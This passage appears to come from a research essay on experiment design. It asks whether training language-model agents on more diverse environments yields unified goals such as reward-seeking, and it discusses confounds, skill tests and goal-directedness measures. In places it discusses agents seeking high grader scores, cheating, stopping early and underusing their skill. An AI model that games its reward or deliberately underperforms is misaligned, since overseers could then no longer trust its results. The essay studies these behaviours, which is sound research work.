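Judging similarity is difficult because environments that look alike may not teach the same things. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a model on one environment at a time and tested it on others. Before this training, it succeeded at 18% of tasks in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Training on ALFWorld, which has similar object-handling tasks, reduced this to 10%, while training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban reduced it less, to 13%. Zhu and colleagues instead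 compare environments by the abilities that models use in them, which could also help identify environments related to the test.

### Interfaces and the BabyAI dispute

A new environment usually brings a new interface as well as a new task, and the interface alone can affect transfer. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall was blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. Average success in unfamiliar environments was higher with the extra text in all six comparisons, although individual results varied. For one model trained on ALFWorld, success on WebShop was 23.8% with the extra text and 15.2% without it, but success on Sokoban was lower with the text, at 11.2% compared with 14.0%. The WebShop figure was still below the 34.4% the model achieved before ALFWorld training, so the extra text reduced the damage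 from narrow training but didn't eliminate it.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the interface in another way, by presenting the same tasks as text or images. They compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on the whole mixture. The mixture lowered average performance by 1.3% with text, from 70.4 to 69.5, and by 10.7% with images, from 48.4 to 43.2. A dose-response experiment could therefore find that diversity helps or hurts partly because of how it presents the tasks.

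Researchers disagree about whether BabyAI's interface explains why training on it transfers poorly. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Unlike their other four environments, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list and became worse at reasoning through long tasks, but they did not train a model on BabyAI without the list.

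Some of their results fit this explanation poorly. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model also improved slightly on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which have no list either.

The direct test is to train two copies of a model on BabyAI that differ only in whether the list appears. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the list made almost no difference. Success on BabyAI rose from about 27% to 32% either way, and success on ALFWorld stayed at 1.3%. The copy trained with the list also did not seem to depend strongly on it. When tested without the list, it still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 19% for the untrained model.

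The comparison does not settle the dispute, because each version had only one full training run and ALFWorld success was already too low to fall much further. It also left out the larger model and WebShop, the combination that showed the sharp drop. Task structure is another possible cause. BabyAI rewards going straight to a visible object, a habit that may fail in environments that require a long search.

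Researchers can keep interfaces from confounding a diversity experiment by building each task with several interfaces and using the same mix of them at every diversity level. A smaller experiment could use one interface throughout, but it would show less about transfer to other interfaces.

### Differences in difficulty

Collections can also differ in task difficulty. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard groups by how often an untrained model solved them. The smaller model solved 93.8% of the full ALFWorld test set after training on hard ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.1% after training on easy ones. On SearchQA, training on easy tasks worked slightly better, at 36.6% against 35.3%. It is therefore hard to predict whether harder tasks will help, and matching the number of environments does not remove the effect of difficulty.

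In RLVE, the difficulty of the training problems probably changed with the size of the environment collection. Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level once the model answers 90% of the current hardest ones correctly. Over 400 updates of 128 problems each, a model that trains only on multiplication gets 51,200 multiplication problems, while a model that trains on 256 environments gets about 200 problems from each. After 400 updates on the largest collection, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment and the model.

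Researchers should record these levels and check whether they explain the differences in transfer. Liu and colleagues ran a related check on the amount learned by doubling the length of training on Sokoban, which raised the gain on Sokoban from about 36 points to 68. The resulting models still ranked above those trained on ALFWorld or WebShop in unfamiliar environments, so learning more in the training environment did not by itself explain worse transfer.

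Difficulty is easier to balance before training. Researchers can run the starting model on every candidate environment, sort the environments into bands by success rate, and draw the same proportion from each band at every diversity level. A collection of one environment can include only one band, so the separate draws at that level should rotate through the bands.

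## Holding compute, samples and parameters equal

Adding training environments always changes something else about the training. If an agent trains on E environments and completes s episodes in each, where an episode is one attempt from start to finish, the total number of episodes is

T = E × s.

Raising E must raise T, lower s, or both. Suppose the laboratory can run up to 64,000 episodes for each of its four copies.

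| Environments | Episodes in each, if the total is always 64,000 | Total episodes, if each environment always gets 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |

Fixing the total amount of training, as RLVE did in its comparison, confounds the number of environments with the depth of practice in each. The copy trained on one environment spends 64 times as long there as the copy trained on 64 environments spends in any of its own. If the single-environment copy transfers badly, long practice in one environment may have eroded abilities it already had. Training for 1,000 episodes per environment makes the depth of practice equal, but the 64-environment copy then trains for 64 times as long overall. Better transfer or a change in goals could then come from the extra training.

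A simple model shows how far apart the two answers can be. Let the transfer score be

score = a + b·log E + c·log s,

where b is the benefit of more environments at constant practice in each, and c is the benefit of more practice in the same environments. Since log s = log T − log E, this is the same as

score = a + (b − c)·log E + c·log T.

An experiment with fixed practice per environment measures b, the benefit of more environments. An experiment with fixed total practice measures b − c, where c is the benefit of more practice per environment. Suppose each fourfold increase in environments adds 6 points and each fourfold increase in practice per environment adds 4. Going from 1 to 64 environments then adds 18 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. If the benefit of practice were 8 points instead of 4, the score in the second experiment would fall by 6 points, even though b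 is the same.

To estimate both effects, researchers need a factorial design, which pairs each number of environments with each total number of episodes. The cells below show the number of episodes per environment.

| Total episodes | 1 environment | 4 environments | 16 environments | 64 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 64,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
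| 256,000 | 256,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

The total is constant along each row, and practice per environment is constant along each diagonal from upper left to lower right. The grid can also test the simple model's assumption that extra episodes don't help more when there are many environments.

For each draw of environments, the 12 cells may need only four training runs, because copies saved at 16,000 and 64,000 episodes of a 256,000-episode run can stand in for shorter runs. This works if the run draws evenly on all its environments from the start and keeps its learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) constant. If the learning rate shrinks towards the end of training, a copy saved partway is not equivalent to one from a shorter run.

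Which quantity is held constant also affects how soon a drive toward reward could appear. The 64-fold speed-up calculated earlier from the equations of *Physics of RL* assumes that each copy of the environment contributes as much training as the single one did. If the 64 copies share the original amount, reward-seeking reasoning and local skill both grow at a 64th of those rates, so the equations predict the same outcome after 64 times as long. An experiment that fixes total training might therefore end before reward-seeking becomes common, and show no effect.

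### Diversity against quantity in CUA-Gym and DIVE

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built 110 environments for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Most are working imitations of web applications, such as a mail client or an online shop. They used these imitations to train three copies of a 35-billion-parameter language model.

| Arm | Applications | Trajectories from each | Total |
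|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mid | 80 | 38 | about 3,000 |
| Broad | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

They tested the copies on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of mostly desktop application tasks. Wang's slides, *CUA-Gym*, report a gain of 1.0 percentage point from the narrow arm to the mid arm, and a further 1.9 points from the mid arm to the broad arm. Using eight times as many applications with the same amount of data helped a little, and doubling the data helped about twice as much.

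Both gains are small for a test of this size. *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026), a blog post on the project, lists 369 tasks in one evaluation and 360 in another, so 1.0 point is about four tasks and 1.9 points is about seven. For a model that solves half the tasks, a single score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Differences between copies are less noisy than this if the copies tend to succeed on the same tasks, but distinguishing either gain from zero would take repeated runs.

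Wang and colleagues conclude that more trajectories cannot substitute for more applications. They did not include the arm that would test this, with 10 applications and 600 trajectories per application. If doubling the data also added 1.9 points there, that arm would score above the mid arm and only 1.0 point below the broad one.

All three copies learned by imitating a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only its fully successful attempts at the tasks. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning because they judged that it would take too much compute for this comparison. A full reinforcement learning run on the same model took about 5 days on 192 graphics processors, or 23,040 GPU-hours. Testing four diversity levels with five random draws each would require 20 such runs, or about 460,000 GPU-hours.

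Imitation is a reasonable way to study skill but is of little use for studying goals. The copies were never scored on their own attempts, so training could not reward them for working out what a grader scores highly. They could pick up that habit only if the teacher's attempts already showed it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used imitation in *DIVE* and found a much larger benefit from diversity. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to use software tools, such as drug databases and stock-market data. One series of runs kept the data at 12,000 trajectories while the pool of tools grew from 174, mostly financial, to 373 that also covered medicine, biology and academic research. Another series used only web search and page browsing while the data grew from 12,000 to 48,000 trajectories. The table compares the most diverse run with the two ends of the second series. The averages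 are simple means of the ten scores.

| Test | Untrained model | 373 tools, 12,000 | 2 tools, 12,000 | 2 tools, 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinSearchComp T2 (financial search) | 28.6 | 62.0 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| FinSearchComp T3 (financial search) | 7.1 | 29.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 38.4 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 29.7 |
| GAIA (web research) | 22.4 | 50.5 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
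| BrowseComp (web research) | 1.3 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 6.4 | 13.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch (web research) | 24.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 10.8 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Toolathlon (many applications) | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 14.2 | 29.9 | 21.5 | 22.7 |

The diverse run beat a run with four times as much data by an average of 7.2 points. Its lead averaged about 1 point on GAIA, BrowseComp, HLE and Xbench-DeepSearch, where search and browsing are the right tools, and more than 11 points on the other six scores. On patient records and software repair, training with two tools made the model worse.

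Much of the 7.2 points therefore comes from choosing an unusually narrow comparison. Chen and colleagues also increased the data for the financial tools alone, which completes a two-by-two design. The figures are averages of the same ten scores.

| Training tools | 12,000 trajectories | 48,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly finance (174 tools) | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Four specialist domains (373 tools) | 29.9 | 31.8 |

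Diversity still helps more than extra data here, but by a smaller margin. The four-domain run with 12,000 trajectories scores 2.9 points higher than the finance run with 48,000. The benefits of diversity and extra data also overlap, since quadrupling the data adds 5.1 points with finance tools but only 1.9 with all four domains. The simple model above, which treats the two benefits as additive, would be wrong for these results.

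Several differences could explain why diversity mattered more in DIVE than in CUA-Gym. The narrow arm in CUA-Gym already had ten applications, all operated through the same clicks and keystrokes, so adding seventy more may have helped less. DIVE's new domains brought new kinds of tools, and one of those domains, medicine, was also covered by a test on patient records, where the score rose from 38.8 to 43.6 when medical tools were added to the financial ones.

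The two experiments may also have held different things constant. Every DIVE run in these comparisons had 300 weight updates. If each update used 64 trajectories, as in the main DIVE run, training used 19,200 trajectories, enough to cover the smaller set 1.6 times but only 40% of the larger one. The extra data would then have reduced repetition without increasing the amount of training. The CUA-Gym copies shared their training settings. If these specified a number of passes through the data, the broad arm had twice as many updates as the mid arm, which alone could make data quantity look more important in CUA-Gym.

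DIVE also includes reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Averaged over different orders of adding domains, reinforcement learning raised the score by 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two and 5.6 with four. Chen and colleagues interpret the larger gain with four domains as reinforcement learning amplifying the benefit of diversity. But the gain did not rise steadily with the number of domains, and the four-domain runs also had four times as much imitation data and four times as many reinforcement-learning tasks as the one-domain runs (3,200 instead of 800).

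### When new environments bring new tasks

In many scaling experiments, each environment has its own tasks, so adding environments also adds tasks. *EnvFactory* compares training on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and the full set has 2,575 training conversations, about 30 per environment. Unless the researchers added conversations to the smaller subsets, the model with 50 environments had about 1,500, and moving to 85 increased both environments and conversations by 70%. The better scores could then come from the greater variety or from the additional training data.

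To separate the two, the researchers could draw 1,500 conversations in total for every subset. Each environment would then supply 30 conversations in a subset of 50 environments, 20 in a subset of 75, and about 18 in a subset of 85.

The uneven spacing of the subsets is a further problem. Scores rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, and EnvFactory suggests this may be because later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second adds 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

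EnvFactory's comparison with rival collections suggests that the number of environments alone is a poor predictor of performance. With a 4-billion-parameter model, EnvFactory's 85 environments and 2,575 tasks gave an overall score of 30.8. EnvScaler's 191 environments and 11,572 tasks gave 29.6, and Agent World Model's 526 environments and 3,315 tasks gave 25.5. The three collections differ in how their makers built and checked them, so the ranking is not evidence that fewer environments are better.

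### What equal compute means

Copies trained on the same number of episodes may still use different amounts of computation. Researchers can match the number of update steps (the times training changes the weights), the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model generates, or the total number of arithmetic operations, which also includes those used to read observations and compute updates. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six per parameter for each token it trains on.

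Agents trained on the same number of episodes can process different numbers of tokens, because episodes are longer in some environments than in others. An episode in CUA-Gym can last 100 turns and take up roughly 200,000 tokens including screenshots, far more than a multiplication problem needs. Episode length can also change during training. As CUA-Gym's models learned to put several actions into one turn, their episodes became 33–45% shorter at the same level of performance. GPU-hours are easy to record but include idle time. In CUA-Gym, the processors that computed updates spent much of their time waiting for episodes to finish.

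Update steps and tokens come apart further because some prompts teach the model nothing. The usual algorithms have the model make a group of attempts at each prompt and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

Attempts with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and attempts with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If all G attempts earn the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For a task that the model solves with probability p, and that it can only pass or fail, this happens with probability

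p^G + (1 − p)^G.

CUA-Gym used 16 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all 16 succeed or all 16 fail is close to zero at p = 0.5, 44% at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 85% at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

This affects a diversity experiment because the copies reach different success rates. Suppose the copy trained on one environment solves each of its prompts 95% of the time, while the copy trained on 64 environments solves each of its prompts about half the time. In a batch of 128 prompts, the first copy learns from about 72 and the second from nearly all. If the training program discards uninformative prompts and draws replacements until it has 128 informative ones, the first copy needs about 229 prompts per update. The two copies then match in update steps and informative prompts, but the first generates about 1.8 times as many attempts.

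Filtering tasks before training takes compute that a count of update steps leaves out. Chen and colleagues had their model attempt each of 38,000 tasks eight times and kept 3,200 that it solved between one and five times. That took 304,000 attempts before the first reinforcement-learning update.

For questions about goals, the number of updates from informative prompts is probably the best measure to match, because it is closest to the amount of selection each copy has been through. If researchers also record episodes, tokens and operations whenever they save a copy, they can plot the same runs against each measure and check whether the conclusion depends on which measure they use.

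### Comparing at a fixed budget or at the plateau

A fixed budget can favour whichever copy learns fastest at the start. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the whole course of training with a curve. If C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and R(C) the pass rate after that much compute, then

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

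A is the plateau that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers fitted such curves to an 8-billion-parameter model training on mathematics problems, leaving out the earliest part of training, where the fit was unstable. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the pass rate up to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. Some training methods that did best with little compute reached lower plateaus. Other changes affected how fast the model learned but barely changed the plateau.

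Diversity could produce the same kind of reversal. In an invented example, two copies start at a pass rate of 30% in unfamiliar environments, and B is 1 for both. The copy trained on 4 environments plateaus at 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The copy trained on 64 plateaus at 70% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | 4 environments | 64 environments |
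|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 49% | 62% |
| Plateau | 50% | 70% |

A lab that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would conclude that diversity slightly hurts transfer. At 2,000 it would find no effect, and at the plateau a gain of 20 points.

Comparing copies at equal compute shows how much skill each training set has produced by that point, while comparing them at the plateau shows how much it can eventually produce. Neither comparison isolates the effect of diversity on goals. At equal compute, the copy trained on 64 environments may be at an earlier stage of training, and its choices may still be changing. At the plateau, it has trained for longer, which can also change its goals, as in Geodesic's simulation of honest work and cheating. Researchers should therefore repeat the goal tests on copies saved throughout each run. They can then compare diversity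 levels at equal compute, at the plateau or, with the tests in the next section, at equal skill.

Each diversity level needs its own fitted curve, because Khatri and colleagues state the equation for a fixed model and fixed training data. They also fitted it to 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so transfer to unfamiliar environments may not follow the same shape. The equation describes a pass rate that only rises, but narrow training can make transfer worse. In DIVE's runs with two tools, the average score was 21.5 with 12,000 trajectories, 23.7 with 24,000 and 22.7 with 48,000. These were separate runs, not one long run, but a transfer curve that rose and then fell would have a peak instead of a plateau.

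### Capacity per environment

The last quantity to hold equal is the number of parameters. A network with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion per environment when it trains on one environment, and 125 million per environment when it trains on 64. Adding environments leaves less capacity for separate responses to each one, although networks don't divide their parameters this neatly.

This shrinkage alone could produce a unified goal. If 64 sets of local heuristics don't fit into the network, training may settle on a common rule because it needs fewer parameters. The experiment would then show a shared goal emerging as diversity rose, even though a larger network trained on the same 64 environments might never develop one.

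Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of environments would keep P/E constant, but the copy trained on 64 environments would have 64 times as many parameters as the copy trained on one. Larger models are usually more capable in general. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model reached a higher plateau than the 8-billion-parameter one. As with the number of episodes, researchers need to vary both quantities separately.

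Researchers could train networks of 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters at each of several levels of environment diversity. For each size, they would find the smallest number of training environments at which the agent's choices become consistent across unrelated environments. The table gives invented results for three possible causes.

| Network size | Limited capacity | Diversity itself | Greater ability of larger models |
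|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 environments | 64 environments | 256 environments |
| 4 billion | 64 environments | 64 environments | 64 environments |
| 16 billion | 256 environments | 64 environments | 16 environments |

If the threshold rises in proportion to network size, that suggests capacity is the cause. In that column, consistent choices always appear at about 62 million parameters per environment. The threshold could also fall with size, for example because larger models are better at working out what each environment rewards. If it stays at 64 environments whatever the size, capacity is probably not the cause, although larger models' greater ability might have cancelled out its effect.

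EnvFactory reports a small sweep of this kind that measures skill. Its models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 85. That range is too narrow to reveal a capacity limit, and none of the tests concerned goals.

Researchers can vary capacity without changing the model's general ability by using adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. They freeze the original weights and train only the adapter, so copies of the same model can have different capacities for learning. If copies with small adapters develop consistent choices at 16 environments and copies with large adapters do so only at 256, limited capacity is the likely cause of the earlier consistency. A small adapter may also limit how much skill a copy gains, so this comparison needs a separate skill test.

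For models that mix many specialised sub-networks, researchers should report both the total number of parameters and the number used per token. The CUA-Gym model, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. The smaller number determines the computation per token, while the total is probably the better guide to how many separate responses the model can store.

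## Measuring skill separately from goals

Even if all four copies learn from the same number of informative prompts, the copy trained on 64 environments may be the most skilled, because broader practice can teach more per prompt. The experimenters therefore need a separate estimate of each copy's skill.

### Companion skill tests

A companion skill test repeats a goal test, except that the experimenters tell or show the agent which outcome to pursue. Suppose that in the goal test, they put an agent in mazes that each contain a red gem and a blue ring, and give it no instruction. In the companion test, they use the same mazes but tell the agent to fetch the gem in half of them and the ring in the other half.

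The results give an estimate of k, the skill term in the choice model P(A) = σ(k·w). Treat the instruction as adding a preference of strength 1 for the named object. The agent's own preference, w, then helps when the instruction names A and gets in the way when it names B, so the two success rates are

s_A = σ(k(1 + w)) and s_B = σ(k(1 − w)).

Taking the log-odds of a rate, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)), undoes the function σ. Averaging the two log-odds cancels w and leaves k, and the goal test then gives w:

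k = ½[logit(s_A) + logit(s_B)]

w = logit(P(A))/k.

The invented results below would show that the earlier rise in the choice rate, from 62% to 82%, came from skill alone.

| Copy | Reaches A when told to | Reaches B when told to | Chooses A without instruction | k | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 82% | 62% | 62% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 64 environments | 99% | 82% | 82% | 3 | 0.5 |

The companion test must be hard enough for every copy to fail sometimes, because log-odds become infinite at a 100% success rate. Højmark and colleagues, who also work in log-odds, avoid this by, in effect, adding one success and one failure to every count. With that correction, however, the skill estimate for an agent that never fails mostly reflects the number of attempts. Succeeding in all of 30 attempts gives a log-odds of 3.4, and succeeding in all of 300 gives 5.7.

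The calculation also assumes that every copy is equally responsive to instructions. If diverse training makes a copy more responsive, k will rise even if the copy is no better at getting through mazes. A copy that resists the instruction will look less skilful than it is, which inflates the estimate of w.

When a model doesn't follow a prompt, it can be hard to tell whether it is unable to or is resisting. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to push 12 language models towards or away from four tendencies, such as taking risks, at seven levels. The models then answered multiple-choice questions easy enough that skill would not limit them. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9. But one model barely responded to prompts about introversion,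 with a correlation of 0.12. Another stayed cautious about answering beyond its knowledge even when told to be bold, and the researchers could not tell whether it was unable to follow the prompt or resisted it.

Experimenters can check for this by removing the ring from the maze, so that the agent needs no instruction, and recording how often it reaches the gem. They can also briefly train a duplicate of the agent with reward only for the gem, which is close to how Shah and colleagues define capability. If the agents rank the same way in every version of the test, differences in obedience are unlikely to explain the ranking.

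What a skill test measures also depends on how much the experimenters tell the agent. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives agents an accurate plan written by people and measures how reliably they turn each step into clicks and typing. This tests execution but not planning. If diverse training mainly improves planning, a companion test that supplies the plan will miss the improvement, and the experimenters may then attribute its effects to a change of goal.

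### How much of its skill an agent uses

An agent can also fail because it does not fully use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing an agent's score with the score it could have reached by using its abilities fully. For an agent with policy π and capability level c, on a task with return R, they define goal-directedness as

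GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

Here π₀ is a policy that acts at random, and the maximum is over all policies π* with capability level c. Suppose random actions score 12 points on a task, the agent scores 17, and full use of its abilities would score 18. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 12)/(18 − 12) = 5/6, or about 0.83. A weaker agent that scores 15, the most its abilities allow, gets (15 − 12)/(15 − 12) = 1, because it uses all the skill it has even though it performs worse.

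If random actions score zero, the formula is a rearrangement of the one in the first section, where success rate is aim multiplied by ability. Dividing a copy's success rate by its ability therefore gives the share of attempts with the right aim.

The attainable score is the hard part to measure because nobody observes it directly, so Everitt and colleagues predict it from subtasks. In their simplest task, a language model must build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure each block any number of times, but every reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors.

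A simulation then takes the blocks from a real attempt, adds an error drawn from the height-estimation subtask to each height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records their true combined height. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 cm high and the errors are −1.0, 0 and +0.2 cm. The estimates are 8.0, 8.6 and 8.4 cm, so the simulated agent stacks the second and third blocks and gets 16.8 cm, when the best tower would have been 17.6 cm. The attainable score is the average over 10,000 such draws, and it allows for the mistakes the model makes even when it only has to estimate a height.

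The other three tasks use the same method with more subtasks:

- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The subtasks are listing the possible arrangements, working out their heights, and picking the best.
- Plan and Execute adds building the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an excerpt from Wikipedia interrupts the task.
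- The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be noise. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements of each block, but took only one. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something fairly stable about each model.

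Having more text to keep track of did not by itself explain why the models fell short on the full task. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

The measure still depends on the models being able to combine the subtasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, competence at subtasks does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. If combining subtasks is a separate skill, the simulation overestimates the agent's skill, and the agent looks less motivated than it is. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the four tasks some needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the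 best. In a diversity experiment, training on 64 environments could well improve the ability to combine subtasks, which would raise measured goal-directedness even if effort had not changed.

The opposite error occurs if an agent also slacks on the subtasks, because its attainable score is then underestimated and its goal-directedness overestimated. Prompts can cause this slacking. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models, including GPT-4o, that a task was futile or meaningless, and the models gave shorter and worse answers. Encouraging prompts had mixed effects. Everitt and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but left it far below its attainable score. Companion tests should therefore give every copy the same prompt wording and avoid wording that discourages any of them.

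### Newer models that stop early

Studies of newer models describe similar behaviour but don't estimate an attainable score. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 38 of them the agent had settled on a poor strategy without exploring enough.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing length. On average, the models completed 90.4% of the component goals in the shortest tasks and 46.8% in the longest. They also stopped early more often as tasks got longer. Among failed attempts in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54% of those at the longest tasks had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half the permitted tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% of those at the shortest. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol declared itself done after finishing 11 of 81 required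 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls.

This apparent low effort may reflect the software around the model, which strongly affected its results. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the main set-up and 84% of the time in Codex, which gave it a different tool interface and managed its memory differently. An attainable score measured in one set-up may be far too high or too low for another, so the companion test and the goal test need to run on the same software.

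### Effort towards a given goal

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as effort towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that it does not measure effort towards goals that a model has from its training. For instance, if a model had learned to keep its answers short, it would score lower on a task that rewards patient measuring.

The measure therefore cannot show whether diverse training has produced a unified drive. When the grader scores a task as the user intended, a copy whose goal is to do what the user asks and a copy whose goal is a high score can both have a goal-directedness of 1. A low value is also ambiguous, since a copy with a strong goal of its own and a copy with no goal could both neglect the task. The measure is most useful as a check on effort before the goal tests begin.

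### Looking inside the agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through fully visible grids drawn in text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

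Some of the tests changed a grid without making it harder, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows with its columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on success or on the share of moves that were optimal. An agent with a local heuristic such as "run right" would have failed when the grid was reflected. These changes would suit a diversity experiment because they keep the required skill constant. If a copy's success fell after a reflection, a lack of general navigation skill would be an unlikely reason.

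Other tests added a key as a second object to pursue. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes and the key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. If it would otherwise have used both routes equally often, the key made it 17 percentage points more likely to choose that route.

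The door test serves as a companion skill test because it shows that the agent can find its way and knows what a key is for. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for the detours. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. This could be a local heuristic triggered by keys, and the experiment gives no reason to suppose anything broader.

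To find out how the model represented each grid, the researchers trained *probes*, small networks that predict the contents of every square from the model's internal activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. The probes tended to place the agent and the goal near their true positions but located walls less precisely.

The researchers then compared the agent's mistakes with these decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to the agent's inaccurate picture of the grid, which would make them failures of skill rather than of goals. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The maps also miss information that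 the agent uses. On the largest grids, 61.1% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal in the real grid.

The probes also do not show that the decoded information drives the agent's choices. When the researchers replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the agent's chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activations in every layer. They used only pairs of grids on which the agent already made an optimal move, so that poor navigation could not affect the result.

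### Comparing checkpoints at equal skill

Researchers can also match whole agents by performance. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent at different points in training, and pick one from each diversity level so that all have the same transfer score. Then they compare the checkpoints' goals. An advantage of this method is that it needs no formula for how skill affects choices. If a copy trained on one environment and a copy trained on 64 both succeed in 45% of unfamiliar environments but choose differently in the goal test, the difference cannot be due to better overall transfer.

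Selecting checkpoints by transfer is flawed because diversity affects transfer, and transfer depends on both aim and ability. The selection can therefore create a difference in goals or hide one. The table shows two invented cases with two training runs at each diversity level. Transfer is again aim multiplied by ability.

| What diversity changes | Environments | Ability | Aim in the two runs | Transfer in the two runs |
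|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ability | 1 | 50% | 50% and 90% | 25% and 45% |
| Only ability | 64 | 90% | 50% and 90% | 45% and 81% |
| Only aim | 1 | 70% | 40% and 60% | 28% and 42% |
| Only aim | 64 | 70% | 60% and 80% | 42% and 56% |

When diversity changes only ability, average aim is 70% at both levels of diversity. Only two runs have equal transfer, at 45%. The one trained on a single environment has an aim of 90%, and the one trained on 64 has an aim of 50%. Comparing them makes diversity appear to lower aim by 40 percentage points, even though it has no effect on aim. When diversity changes only aim, it raises average aim from 50% to 70%. The runs with equal transfer, both at 42%, have the same aim of 60%, so comparing them hides this increase.

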